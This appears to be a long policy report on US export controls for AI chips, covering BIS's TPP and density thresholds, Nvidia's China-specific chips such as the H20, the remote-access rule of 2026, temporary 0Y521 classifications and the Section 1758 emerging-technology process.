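In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the formula. It dropped the bandwidth condition, so a chip could be controlled for its speed alone, and renamed the speed score total processing performance (TPP). The A800 and H800 had the same TPP as the chips they were based on, so both now needed licences. BIS set 17 November as the effective date, which gave Nvidia a month to ship chips before the new rule applied. Nvidia then told investors that officials had informed it by letter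 on 23 October that the licence requirement applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

The performance density test was new. Without it, a manufacturer could have split a controlled chip into two smaller ones for the customer to use together. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold. But it would also have half the area, 413 square millimetres instead of 826, so its performance density would still be 6.04. The performance density threshold of 5.92 is again just below the A100's figure.

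Entry 3A090 also gained a second paragraph, with milder controls on weaker data-centre chips. An exporter could send these to China without a licence after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, provided BIS did not object. The calculations below use Nvidia's published speeds, but the rule does not count operations that a chip skips because they involve a zero, so the H100's advertised 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second count as 1,979. After the revision, Nvidia made the H20 for China, using the H100's design with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled.

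| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 19.45 | 2.91 |
| Licence: TPP of 4,800 or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Licence: TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notification: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | No, above range | No, above range | No, TPP too low by 32 |
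| Notification: TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | No, above range | No, above range | No, density too low by 0.29 |

The H20 was therefore exempt even from the notification duty. It was close to the fastest chip that could be made from a single piece of silicon without triggering that duty. At a TPP just under 2,400, a chip needs an area of more than about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, and standard chip-making equipment cannot print a single chip much larger than 850 square millimetres. A manufacturer could go further by combining several large pieces of silicon, but at a TPP of 2,400 it would need more than 1,500 square millimetres to keep the density below 1.6. The density limit worked in that it made an exempt chip expensive to build, since Nvidia had to use as much silicon as in an H100 to deliver 15% of the H100's TPP.

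The threshold of 4,800 had also begun to cover consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,280. BIS let exporters send such chips to China under the notification procedure if the manufacturer had not designed or marketed them for data centres. To avoid this procedure, Nvidia released a slower version for China in December 2023, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,710.

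### The H20 and the letter of April 2025

The H20 scored low on the formula but had fast links to other chips and fast memory, which the formula did not count. Its link ran at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the speed of the A800's and H800's. BIS had removed the only limit on link speed when it dropped the bandwidth condition. The H20 could also read 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

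Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions, because the chip has to read through the model's parameters to produce each word or part of a word. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 serving a single user can read them at most 57 times a second, and an H100 at most 48 times. The H100 regains its lead when it serves many users at once, since each reading of the parameters then supports much more arithmetic, and it is far better for training. But the formula rated the H20 at 15% of an H100, which badly understated its value for answering questions, one of the main uses of AI chips. This stale-metric problem appeared within months of the formula's publication.

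BIS did not revise the formula. Instead, on 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This replaced the published metric with a better one, though only for one manufacturer. A letter is quick and leaves no time for stockpiling. But other firms cannot read the test to find out whether their own products are lawful, and nobody outside the government can check the reasoning behind it.

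The restriction did not last, although the chip had not changed. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

### Memory, factories and the AI Diffusion Rule

Between the H20's arrival and the April letter, BIS issued three rules that left the chip alone.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The rule took effect three days before the Federal Register published it. It introduced another density measure, the memory's bandwidth divided by its area, with a threshold of two gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The rule was intended to deny this memory to Chinese firms making their own AI processors.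 The new control excluded memory already packaged with a processor, so it covered the H20's memory only when sold separately.

The factory rule of January 2025 addressed a different weakness. A chip maker in Taiwan could not always tell whether a design firm ordering chips was acting for a restricted Chinese company. Under the rule, BIS presumed that an advanced chip was controlled unless the factory rebutted that presumption.

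The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month used a new measure, the total TPP of all the chips that a country or customer received. It required licences worldwide but exempted companies from 18 close allies on certain conditions. It allotted most other countries 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Under a licence exception, a smaller buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, and according to JD Supra, exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, roughly 200 H100s. The rule also controlled the parameters of some unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

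BIS took these steps to prevent diversion to China and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, not because the chips had changed. In its comments of April 2025, the SIA objected that the rule was out of date because it covered mature chips already installed around the world, and disputed BIS's claim that it addressed only the frontier of AI development (SIA, 2025). The SIA had an obvious interest in selling those chips, but its complaint was accurate, because a worldwide licensing system that started at a TPP of 4,800 included the A100, which was by then nearly five years old.

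Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The comment period closed the same day (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Two days earlier, the new administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would withdraw it, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO later decided that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. GAO considered the planned withdrawal separately and found it not yet final enough to review (decision reprinted by congress.wiki, 2026).

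Exporters thus spent eighteen months with a rule that was formally in effect but that officials had promised not to enforce. Some of its provisions had codified earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty about whether those provisions still applied.

### January 2026: the H200

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, so BIS's 2023 formula covered it from its first shipment in 2024. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed licence applications for exports to China with a presumption of denial. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, and BIS issued the rule changing this policy five weeks later.

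The limits for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, again correspond to particular products. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X as examples. AMD's specification gives the MI325X a TPP of about 20,920, less than half a percent below the limit, and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200, with bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, exceeds both.

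The memory figure is an improvement because BIS had now published a limit on the quantity that had made the H20 attractive. BIS also guarded against chips designed to fit the new limits by confining the policy to products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. If BIS had attached similar conditions to the 2022 limits, the A800 would have been harder to sell.

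The rules limit the number of chips as well as their speed. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders, and the buyer must screen remote users. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year as a result.

BIS changed the policy even though no new chip had made the old one obsolete. It cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, which means it had changed its view of whether selling to China helps or harms that leadership. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips shipped to China from a third country.

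### November 2026: renting instead of buying

Chinese companies barred from buying a B200 could still rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, partly because their data centres sold computing time to Chinese customers. This appeared lawful because BIS had earlier advised, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that a firm providing computing capacity was not shipping the user any commodity, software or technology.

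*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* now requires a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750.

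This is a fairly large allowance. At 16-bit precision, the limit is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so a customer just under it could complete 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's training threshold, in 154 days if the chips ran at their theoretical peak. But the number of chips allowed will shrink with each generation. It takes only 334 B200s to exceed the limit, and it would take 167 of a later chip with twice the TPP. BIS has not included a schedule for raising the limit, so in a few years an ordinary installation could need a licence.

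BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. Besides adding up linked sites, it applied the licence requirement after the sale too. If a data centre later starts renting out enough of its existing chips to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence (National Law Review, 2026). A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempts capacity that customers use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

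Other parts of the rule deal with diversion. Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters or parent companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities, but the rule's summary names only the five. BIS removed two of the ways a factory could rebut the presumption that a chip is controlled, for chips whose designers are in these five countries or in several groups of countries already under control. The designer itself must now generally have approved or authorised status. The increases in the permitted transistor count planned for 2027 and 2029 will therefore help fewer firms than BIS originally intended.

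The immediate cause was at least as political as it was technical. The Tech Portal links the rule's timing to press allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and runs data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. BIS cited advances in cloud computing, which had made it easier to use chips remotely, but companies had rented out computing power long before the first chip controls. BIS was responding late to an existing business that its own controls had made more profitable.

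Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the new limit adds up TPP. As of 1 December 2026, Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) still described the new rule as BIS had issued it, with no correction. Comments remain open until 19 January 2027, so if BIS follows its usual pattern, it will amend the rule later that year.

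### How long each gap stayed open

The lags in the table start from the month Nvidia confirmed a chip or began taking orders, because it did not publish the first shipment dates of its chips for China. The true lags may differ by a month or two.

| Hardware or practice | On the market | Licence requirement by letter | Licence requirement by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | August 2022, after 27 months | October 2022, after 29 months |
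| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023, after 11 months | November 2023, after 12 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023, after 7 months | November 2023, after 8 months |
| H20 | Early 2024 | April 2025, after about 14 months | None that changed the formula to cover it |
| Renting chips abroad | Before the first controls of October 2022 | – | November 2026, 49 months after those controls |

BIS became faster once it had a formula to amend. It took 29 months to control the A100, when it had no suitable metric, and 12 months to control the A800, when it only had to delete a condition and add a density test. Nvidia was still faster, with the A800 on sale within weeks of the 2022 rule and distributors taking orders for the H20 about three months after the 2023 rule took effect. Each time, Nvidia could read the exact limits in the Federal Register and disable parts of an existing design to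 stay within them, which takes far less time than developing a new one.

BIS disputes the last row. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation. On BIS's reading, the largest rental arrangements have needed licences since November 2023, and the lag was thirteen months. But BIS had published advice that selling computing capacity was not an export, and Commerce had taken no action against the arrangements for three years. Because BIS had not made its reading clear to exporters, that reading could hardly have restrained them, so November 2026 is the better date for judging whether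 the rule kept pace.

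## The 0Y521 temporary classification and other rules that expire

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a temporary classification, 0Y521, for products that it wants to control before it has decided how. BIS created the series in April 2012 with emerging technologies in mind. Its recorded uses include no chips or computers, although an unfamiliar AI chip would seem an obvious candidate.

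### How the classification works

The code follows the pattern of the US control list. The 0 is the category for nuclear and miscellaneous goods. The Y stands for one of five letters, depending on the product: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or make something. A new chip would be 0A521, and software for it 0D521. The descriptions are in a separate table. BIS explained in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) that the list already had about 500 entries, and that repeating the series in all ten categories would have added fifty more.

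*BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, by the law firm Arent Fox, describes the 0Y521 approach as "Control First, Ponder Later". BIS can add an item only if the Defense and State departments agree. They must find that it gives the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage", or that foreign policy justifies control. The item must not already be on the control list or the State Department's separate munitions list.

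The official reason for control is regional stability. Exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials consider case by case whether the export could upset a region's military balance. The only standing exception is for the US government's own use, though the three departments can add others for a particular item. Companies cannot appeal against a classification, because it is based on a judgement about national advantage rather than the item's technical characteristics. However, they can petition BIS to change the rule.

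An entry lasts one year from publication. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, but only if the United States has asked the relevant group of governments to adopt a shared control. After three years, the head of BIS can extend it again if they find that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. The 2011 draft did not include this power, and some companies complained that even its three-year maximum was too long. BIS replied that international negotiations might occasionally take more than three years, and removed the maximum.

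If BIS does nothing, the item becomes EAR99, the label for goods that fall under the export regulations but have no entry on the list. Exporters can send EAR99 goods to most buyers without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or certain restricted users.

### The recorded uses

| Item | Listed | Response of other governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensor systems, with software and technology | 28 March 2013 | Declined to control them | Lapsed 28 March 2014 |
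| Software and technology for folding aircraft wings | Before May 2015 | Agreed in 2014 | Permanent entries, 21 May 2015 |
| Epoxy that hides components from X-ray and terahertz imaging | 16 November 2015 | – | End date 16 November 2016; no renewal |
| Lithium targets for making tritium, with technology | 8 August 2016 | Agreed in June 2017 | Permanent entry, 5 April 2018 |
| Software for training a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery | 6 January 2020 | No agreement by January 2022 | Renewed twice; end date 6 January 2023 |

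The list may be incomplete. The wing software was No. 3 in its part of the table and the biosensor software was No. 1, so there was probably a No. 2, which may have been another part of the wing entry.

The biosensor entry is the clearest case of a temporary control expiring as intended. The United States proposed a shared control to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and the group refused. BIS then let the entry lapse. Four months later, *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) removed the expired text because it might confuse readers. The epoxy entry, which BIS added in *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015), was still in the table in June 2026, almost ten years after its end date.

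The tritium entry may have lapsed by accident. It covered targets that produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, inside a reactor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) added them in August 2016, so the one-year term should have ended in August 2017. The United States had just persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, to control the targets too, but BIS did not create the permanent entry until April 2018. The table's amendment history records no extension, so the 0Y521 licence requirement appears to have lapsed for nearly eight months. BIS seems not to have noticed. In *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018), it explained that immediate action would allow it to "continue to prevent exports".

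The geospatial software is the only recorded entry that concerns AI. BIS described it in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). A user marked examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in images or three-dimensional survey data. The software reduced differences in scale, colour and rotation between the examples, used them to train a deep convolutional neural network (a type of program common in image recognition), and then found similar objects elsewhere. The control applied only to software that did all of this and had a graphical interface for it. There was no compute threshold. A developer could avoid the control by leaving out one function or using another kind of network.

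BIS renewed the entry in January 2021 and January 2022. The United States had sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, as the procedure requires, but the pandemic prevented participating governments from formally meeting in 2020 and limited their discussions in 2021. In *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), BIS gave this reason for the second extension. It called the change "merely technical" and offered no new assessment of whether the software still gave the United States an advantage.

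The extension expired on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, in the version of 25 June 2026, still lists that end date and shows no amendment after January 2022. BIS has to publish any extension, and it normally deletes the temporary entry when it moves an item to a permanent one. So the software almost certainly became EAR99 by default, after three years of control and two renewals.

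### Why BIS amended the list directly for chips

The terms of the series largely explain why BIS has not used it for AI chips. The control list already had entries for microprocessors and computers, so it was hard to argue that an ordinary AI chip was missing from it. The licence requirement would also have been far too broad, because in October 2022 BIS wanted to restrict sales of the A100 to China, and a 0Y521 entry would have required licences for sales to Britain and Japan as well. To keep the entry for a second year, the United States would have had to propose a shared control to the Wassenaar governments, which decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could have blocked it.

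Using a 0Y521 entry would not have saved BIS any time either, since interim final rules and private letters already let it act at once. An entry is most useful when officials know which product worries them but cannot yet define the type, because they can list the product by model number. For the A100 they already had a workable metric, and a control based on a model number would have been even easier to evade than the thresholds they chose.

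In 2011, one company suggested that BIS write a new permanent entry whenever it knew enough about a product. BIS rejected the idea because it wanted a shorter list, but it took this approach in 2022 when it created 3A090.

### An accelerator's year in 0Y521

The 0Y521 series might still suit a chip that falls outside 3A090. Suppose an American company starts selling an AI accelerator that calculates with varying voltages, and BIS concludes that no entry on the list describes it. BIS drafts a description, shows it to its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, and obtains agreement from Defense and State. The accelerator is on sale during all of these steps, so the rules are already falling further behind the hardware.

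BIS publishes the entry on 1 March 2027, effective that day. The company needs a licence for every foreign customer except those in Canada. If BIS allows 60 days for comments, as it did for the epoxy, the company can comment during March and April, and would probably ask for an exception for allied countries. Meanwhile, officials decide the first licence applications.

In May and June the agencies have to choose between a permanent American entry, a shared control and no control. A shared control needs a description that other governments can apply. The model number is no longer enough, because the company could sell a slightly different model next year. The engineers therefore have to find a metric for a machine that does not perform separate digital operations, and then set a threshold. If they manage this by July and the United States sends its proposal to the Wassenaar governments, foreign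 experts examine it from August to November and the governments vote in December.

Even if the Wassenaar governments agree, BIS will probably need an extension. They approved the wing-folding controls at their 2014 plenary, and the American rule followed in May 2015. At the same pace, the accelerator's permanent entry would arrive in May 2028, two months after its temporary one ends on 1 March. BIS must spend January and February preparing an extension, and if it misses the date, the company can ship to most of the world without a licence. If the governments put off their decision, BIS can extend the entry until March 2029 and then until March 2030. By then, the company may well be selling a different machine.

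### Whether expiry dates keep rules current

The argument for a sunset clause is that the rule ends unless officials renew it. Outdated rules usually survive because repealing them is nobody's priority. If the 6-MTOPS limit for embargoed countries had needed renewal every few years, somebody would have had to defend it.

Critics of sunsets reply that renewal becomes a formality, or that officials forget it. The 0Y521 record supports both complaints. The duty to seek a shared control does little to prevent routine renewal, because the United States only has to submit a proposal. That was enough to renew the geospatial entry, although other governments had barely discussed it. BIS could have renewed the biosensor entry on the same basis, even after the Australia Group's refusal, but chose to let it lapse. The agency therefore largely determines whether an expiry date leads to a real review.

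Congress put an end date in the Export Administration Act of 1979, the law under which BIS and its predecessor controlled exports, so that it would have to reconsider the controls. The Act lapsed from August 1994 to November 2000, was revived for nine months, and expired for good on 20 August 2001. Three days earlier, President George W. Bush had ordered the regulations to continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict trade after declaring a national emergency. He cited the Export Administration Act's expiry as part of the emergency. Presidents renewed the emergency every August until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018.

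The lapses had little visible effect on compute rules. Most of the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s took effect while the Act was lapsed, as did the new formula of 2006. BIS also created 0Y521, whose entries last one year, when the Act had been lapsed for more than ten years. The sunset was meant to make Congress reconsider export controls, but its main effect was to let presidents run them under emergency powers. Without those powers, a lapse would have been worse, because it would have removed the legal basis for every control at once. Congress gave the 2018 Act no expiry date.

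In the chip rules, BIS has mostly put end dates on permissions. Its October 2022 rule included a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that companies can use without applying. This licence let firms headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries keep sending controlled chips to China for assembly and testing, provided the products were for use elsewhere. It ran until 7 April 2023, giving firms about six months to move the work or apply for their own licences. BIS added further temporary general licences in October 2023, originally set to expire at the end of 2025.

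The rules become stricter when a permission like this expires, but looser when a 0Y521 entry does. A company about to lose a permission has good reason to remind BIS and ask for more time, but it has no incentive to remind BIS to renew a restriction on its own product. A temporary control is therefore more likely than a temporary licence to lapse by accident.

No compute threshold in force in the US chip controls or the EU AI Act is set to expire. The AI Act does put a time limit on the Commission's power to amend its threshold. The reporting thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and the chip allotments in the AI Diffusion Rule ended because a new administration withdrew them.

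If the main chip control had an expiry date and officials failed to agree on a renewal, the fastest chips could go to China as soon as it lapsed. Buyers who saw the date approaching could also postpone their orders until then. Congress or BIS could avoid this by making the stricter outcome the default, for instance by having an exemption expire on a set date while the control stays in place. Manufacturers would then have to argue for renewing the exemption. They know best how the hardware has changed, but they would also have an interest in the outcome.

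## Identifying emerging technologies under Section 1758

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to keep searching for important technologies that its export controls miss. Officials can use a 0Y521 entry only after they have identified a product, which Section 1758 is meant to help them do. Officials named AI chips as a candidate in November 2018, three months after the Act became law. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) almost certainly used a different section of the Act when it controlled those chips in 2022.

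### What Congress ordered

The duty to identify emerging technologies came out of a debate about foreign investment. In 2018 Congress was expanding the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Launches Rulemaking Process on Foundational Technologies* (2020), supporters of the expansion also wanted CFIUS to review some overseas joint ventures, which they saw as effectively acquisitions. Congress gave the export-control agencies the job of protecting sensitive technology in such deals. Section 1758 assigns the task of identifying these technologies to the President, but Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) concluded that in effect BIS has to lead it.

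Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments take part in a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and are not already "critical technologies" under the investment law. That law's definition covers weapons, nuclear items and most goods under serious export controls. The search is therefore limited to products that are not on the control list or have only light controls, such as those that apply mainly to countries that support terrorism.

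Officials must use public and classified information, what CFIUS learns from its reviews, and the advice of BIS's technical committees. They must take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how a control might affect its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

The process must also include a public notice and comment period. Congress set no deadline for identifying these technologies and did not define "emerging" or "foundational".

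Once the agencies identify a technology, Commerce must establish "appropriate controls". At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including arms embargoes such as the one on China. It can do this by regulation, or provisionally by telling a particular company that it needs a licence. However, Commerce does not have to require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers. An AI chip is normally such a product, so even if officials had identified AI chips under Section 1758, Commerce could have allowed ordinary sales without a licence.

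The Secretary of State must propose that the relevant group of governments also control each identified technology. If the group has not done so after three years, the responsible agency "may determine" whether to keep the American control. The control therefore stays in place if the agency does nothing, unlike a 0Y521 entry, which lapses. Commerce must report to CFIUS and to congressional committees at least every 180 days, but Section 1758 does not require it to publish the reports.

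### The notices of 2018 and 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking the public for help in identifying emerging technologies. *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published on 19 November, listed 14 categories, including biotechnology, robotics, hypersonic flight and "smart dust". Three concerned processors. The artificial intelligence category included "AI chipsets", and the microprocessor category included systems-on-chip and stacked memory. The advanced computing category had one example, memory-centric logic, which places arithmetic close to or inside the memory. Quantum computing was in a separate category.

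In the notice, BIS asked how to define an emerging technology, which specific technologies within the categories mattered, how far other countries had developed them, and how mature a technology should be before BIS considered controlling it. The notice contained no metrics or thresholds. Jones Day's *The Emerging List of "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018) noted that people had expected a proposed list of specific technologies.

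Much of what BIS later controlled fell under these headings. It controlled AI chips 47 months after the notice, and high-bandwidth memory, a kind of stacked memory, after six years. Another heading was "AI cloud technologies", and BIS's rule on renting AI chips remotely took effect on 19 November 2026, exactly eight years after the notice. But the list was so broad, with entries such as natural language processing and "total asset visibility", that it was bound to cover most of the technologies that later worried officials. Naming a category is also easier than setting a threshold, and without one a control on "AI chipsets" would have covered the image-recognition circuits in a mobile phone.

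In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to established technologies that a foreign military might depend on. Its *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) listed chip-making equipment and its software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible examples. BIS proposed to look at products that companies could sell to China without a licence, and to treat illegal attempts to obtain them as a sign that foreign programmes depended on them.

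Nvidia announced the A100, a commercial product below the existing control thresholds, three months before the second notice. The notice was meant to identify products of this kind, but BIS did not give AI processors as an example.

### Criticism and the end of the distinction

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. In June 2021, it criticised the Commerce Department for asking for comments twice and then taking no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. The Commission had expected Commerce to draw up lists of emerging and foundational technologies and use them to decide which new controls were needed.

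The delay also affected foreign investment. Jones Day explained that certain deals with American businesses that held "critical technologies" required a filing with CFIUS, and that the term included anything controlled under Section 1758. Until BIS controlled a technology, a foreign investor could take a stake in a company developing it without triggering that requirement.

The Commission was right that BIS had produced no general list, but Congress had told the agencies to "identify" and control technologies and had not asked for a published list. By June 2021, BIS had used Section 1758 to control the geospatial software described in the previous section and several technologies that other governments had agreed to control. A better criticism is that these controls did little to restrict the chips and chip-making equipment mentioned in the two notices.

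In a May 2022 proposal to control four marine toxins, BIS stopped sorting candidate technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* describes this as a step towards faster controls after the previous year's criticism. The statute had never required BIS to define the two terms or treat the two groups differently.

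The distinction between emerging and foundational technologies lasted 42 months after the first notice. It had no legal consequence and was hard to apply. A toxin that chemists have known for decades is hardly emerging, but a new way of making it might be. An AI accelerator would have posed the same problem, because it was a new product built on a long line of graphics chips. Dropping the distinction removed one source of disagreement between agencies, but they still had to agree on which products were essential to national security and where to set the thresholds.

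### What BIS has controlled

In *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, an undated presentation from after December 2024, BIS division directors Gonzalez and Koren count 47 controls under Section 1758. Of these, 46 are multilateral, meaning BIS adopted them after the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group had agreed to them. The other was unilateral and expired in January 2023. That date matches the geospatial software entry, which confirms that BIS let that control lapse.

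The table gives the main controls, with the date of the American rule or proposal.

| Date | Relevant to computing | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers | Microwave transistors, underwater microphones, aircraft that launch rockets |
| January 2020 | Software that trains a neural network on geospatial images | – |
| June 2020 | – | 24 ingredients for chemical weapons; single-use chambers for growing cells |
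| October 2020 | Software for designing the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet chip-making; know-how for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips | Hybrid 3D-printing machine tools, suborbital craft, tools for extracting data from phones |
| October 2021 | – | Software for machines that assemble DNA |
| May 2022 (proposal) | – | Four marine toxins |
| August 2022 | Software for designing gate-all-around chips | Gallium oxide and diamond as semiconductor materials; a combustion method for gas turbines |
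| December 2024 | – | Automated peptide synthesizers |

The total overstates how productive the process was. About half of it appears to come from the chemical-weapon ingredients, if BIS counted each chemical as one control. None of the controls limits processor speed. The controls most relevant to AI chips apply to the software and know-how used to design and manufacture the chips.

The August 2022 control on software for designing gate-all-around transistors was the most timely. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel carrying it, which reduces leakage at very small sizes. The Wassenaar governments agreed to control the software in December 2021, and BIS published the American rule eight months later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* reports that BIS moved this control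 and three others ahead of the rest of the Wassenaar changes because they met the Section 1758 criteria. Samsung had announced its first production of gate-all-around chips at the end of June 2022, so the control came within months of the first commercial chips. The rule restricted the design software, not those chips, and was meant to make it harder for restricted countries to design their own.

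BIS can also set a numerical threshold under Section 1758. Peptide synthesizers make short chains of amino acids, including some toxins. The December 2024 control covers those that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole or more of a peptide in a synthesis. A laboratory can find that figure in a machine's specification, much as a chip exporter can calculate TPP.

### Why the chip rule took another route

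Officials were considering AI chips 18 months before Nvidia announced the A100, but the control on those chips, entry 3A090, did not come from Section 1758. BIS counts 47 controls under that section, and the only unilateral one expired in January 2023. Entry 3A090 is unilateral and still in force, so it cannot be among the 47. When BIS amended the entry in April 2026, it cited as its authority Section 1753, which gives the government general power to control exports.

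The general power was easier to use because BIS did not have to hold a comment period before acting, weigh the effects on American research or propose the control to the Wassenaar governments. Speed was probably not the only reason BIS chose it, because Section 1758 also allows interim controls, including letters to individual companies like the one Nvidia received in August 2022. Besides controlling a type of chip, the October 2022 rule restricted what buyers could use American products for and what Americans could do to help Chinese chip factories, and Section 1758 is poorly suited to such limits.

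The Emerging Technology Steering Committee, the interagency committee that now evaluates candidates, considers six factors, according to Gonzalez and Koren: the technology's maturity, its security risks, whether a control would be workable, its applications and the equipment they need, the American industry, and foreign availability. Most of these would have been clear for the A100 in mid-2020. It was an American design already on sale, with obvious uses in surveillance and weapons research, and foreign companies offered little that could replace it.

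The main difficulty would have been assessing whether a control was workable, which includes considering its harm to American competitiveness. Nvidia estimated in August 2022 that the new licence requirement put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. Officials would also have needed a new metric, but they could probably have devised in 2020 the one they adopted in 2022 if someone had given them the task.

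Section 1758 can do little to keep 3A090 current. BIS controls the chips in that entry for reasons of regional stability, which makes them "critical technologies" under the investment law and excludes them from the Section 1758 search for emerging technologies. The process could still identify a chip that 3A090 does not cover, such as an analog accelerator, but it is not designed to raise a TPP threshold that has begun to cover gaming cards.

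### The case for waiting

BIS and exporters have a serious argument for caution in controlling emerging technologies. If the United States controls a technology alone, foreign customers can buy it elsewhere, and American companies lose revenue that would have funded their next products. Controls on know-how can also require a licence before an engineer explains a design to a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. A young industry has few products and many experiments, so officials may restrict the wrong thing. In 2018 BIS said it wanted controls that would not harm American leadership, and that it did not intend to regulate "fundamental research", broadly the kind that scientists publish.

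Gonzalez and Koren say officials should set a control above the level of technology that buyers can obtain abroad. Their example is dry etching, in which a machine uses plasma to carve circuits into a wafer. In 2015 officials visited a Chinese company that made equipment of the kind the United States controlled, and a factory that used it. BIS then removed the national-security control. In 2023 it added controls on newer machines that etch with atomic precision, which only companies in Wassenaar countries could supply. The President can keep a control despite foreign supply if removing it would harm national security.

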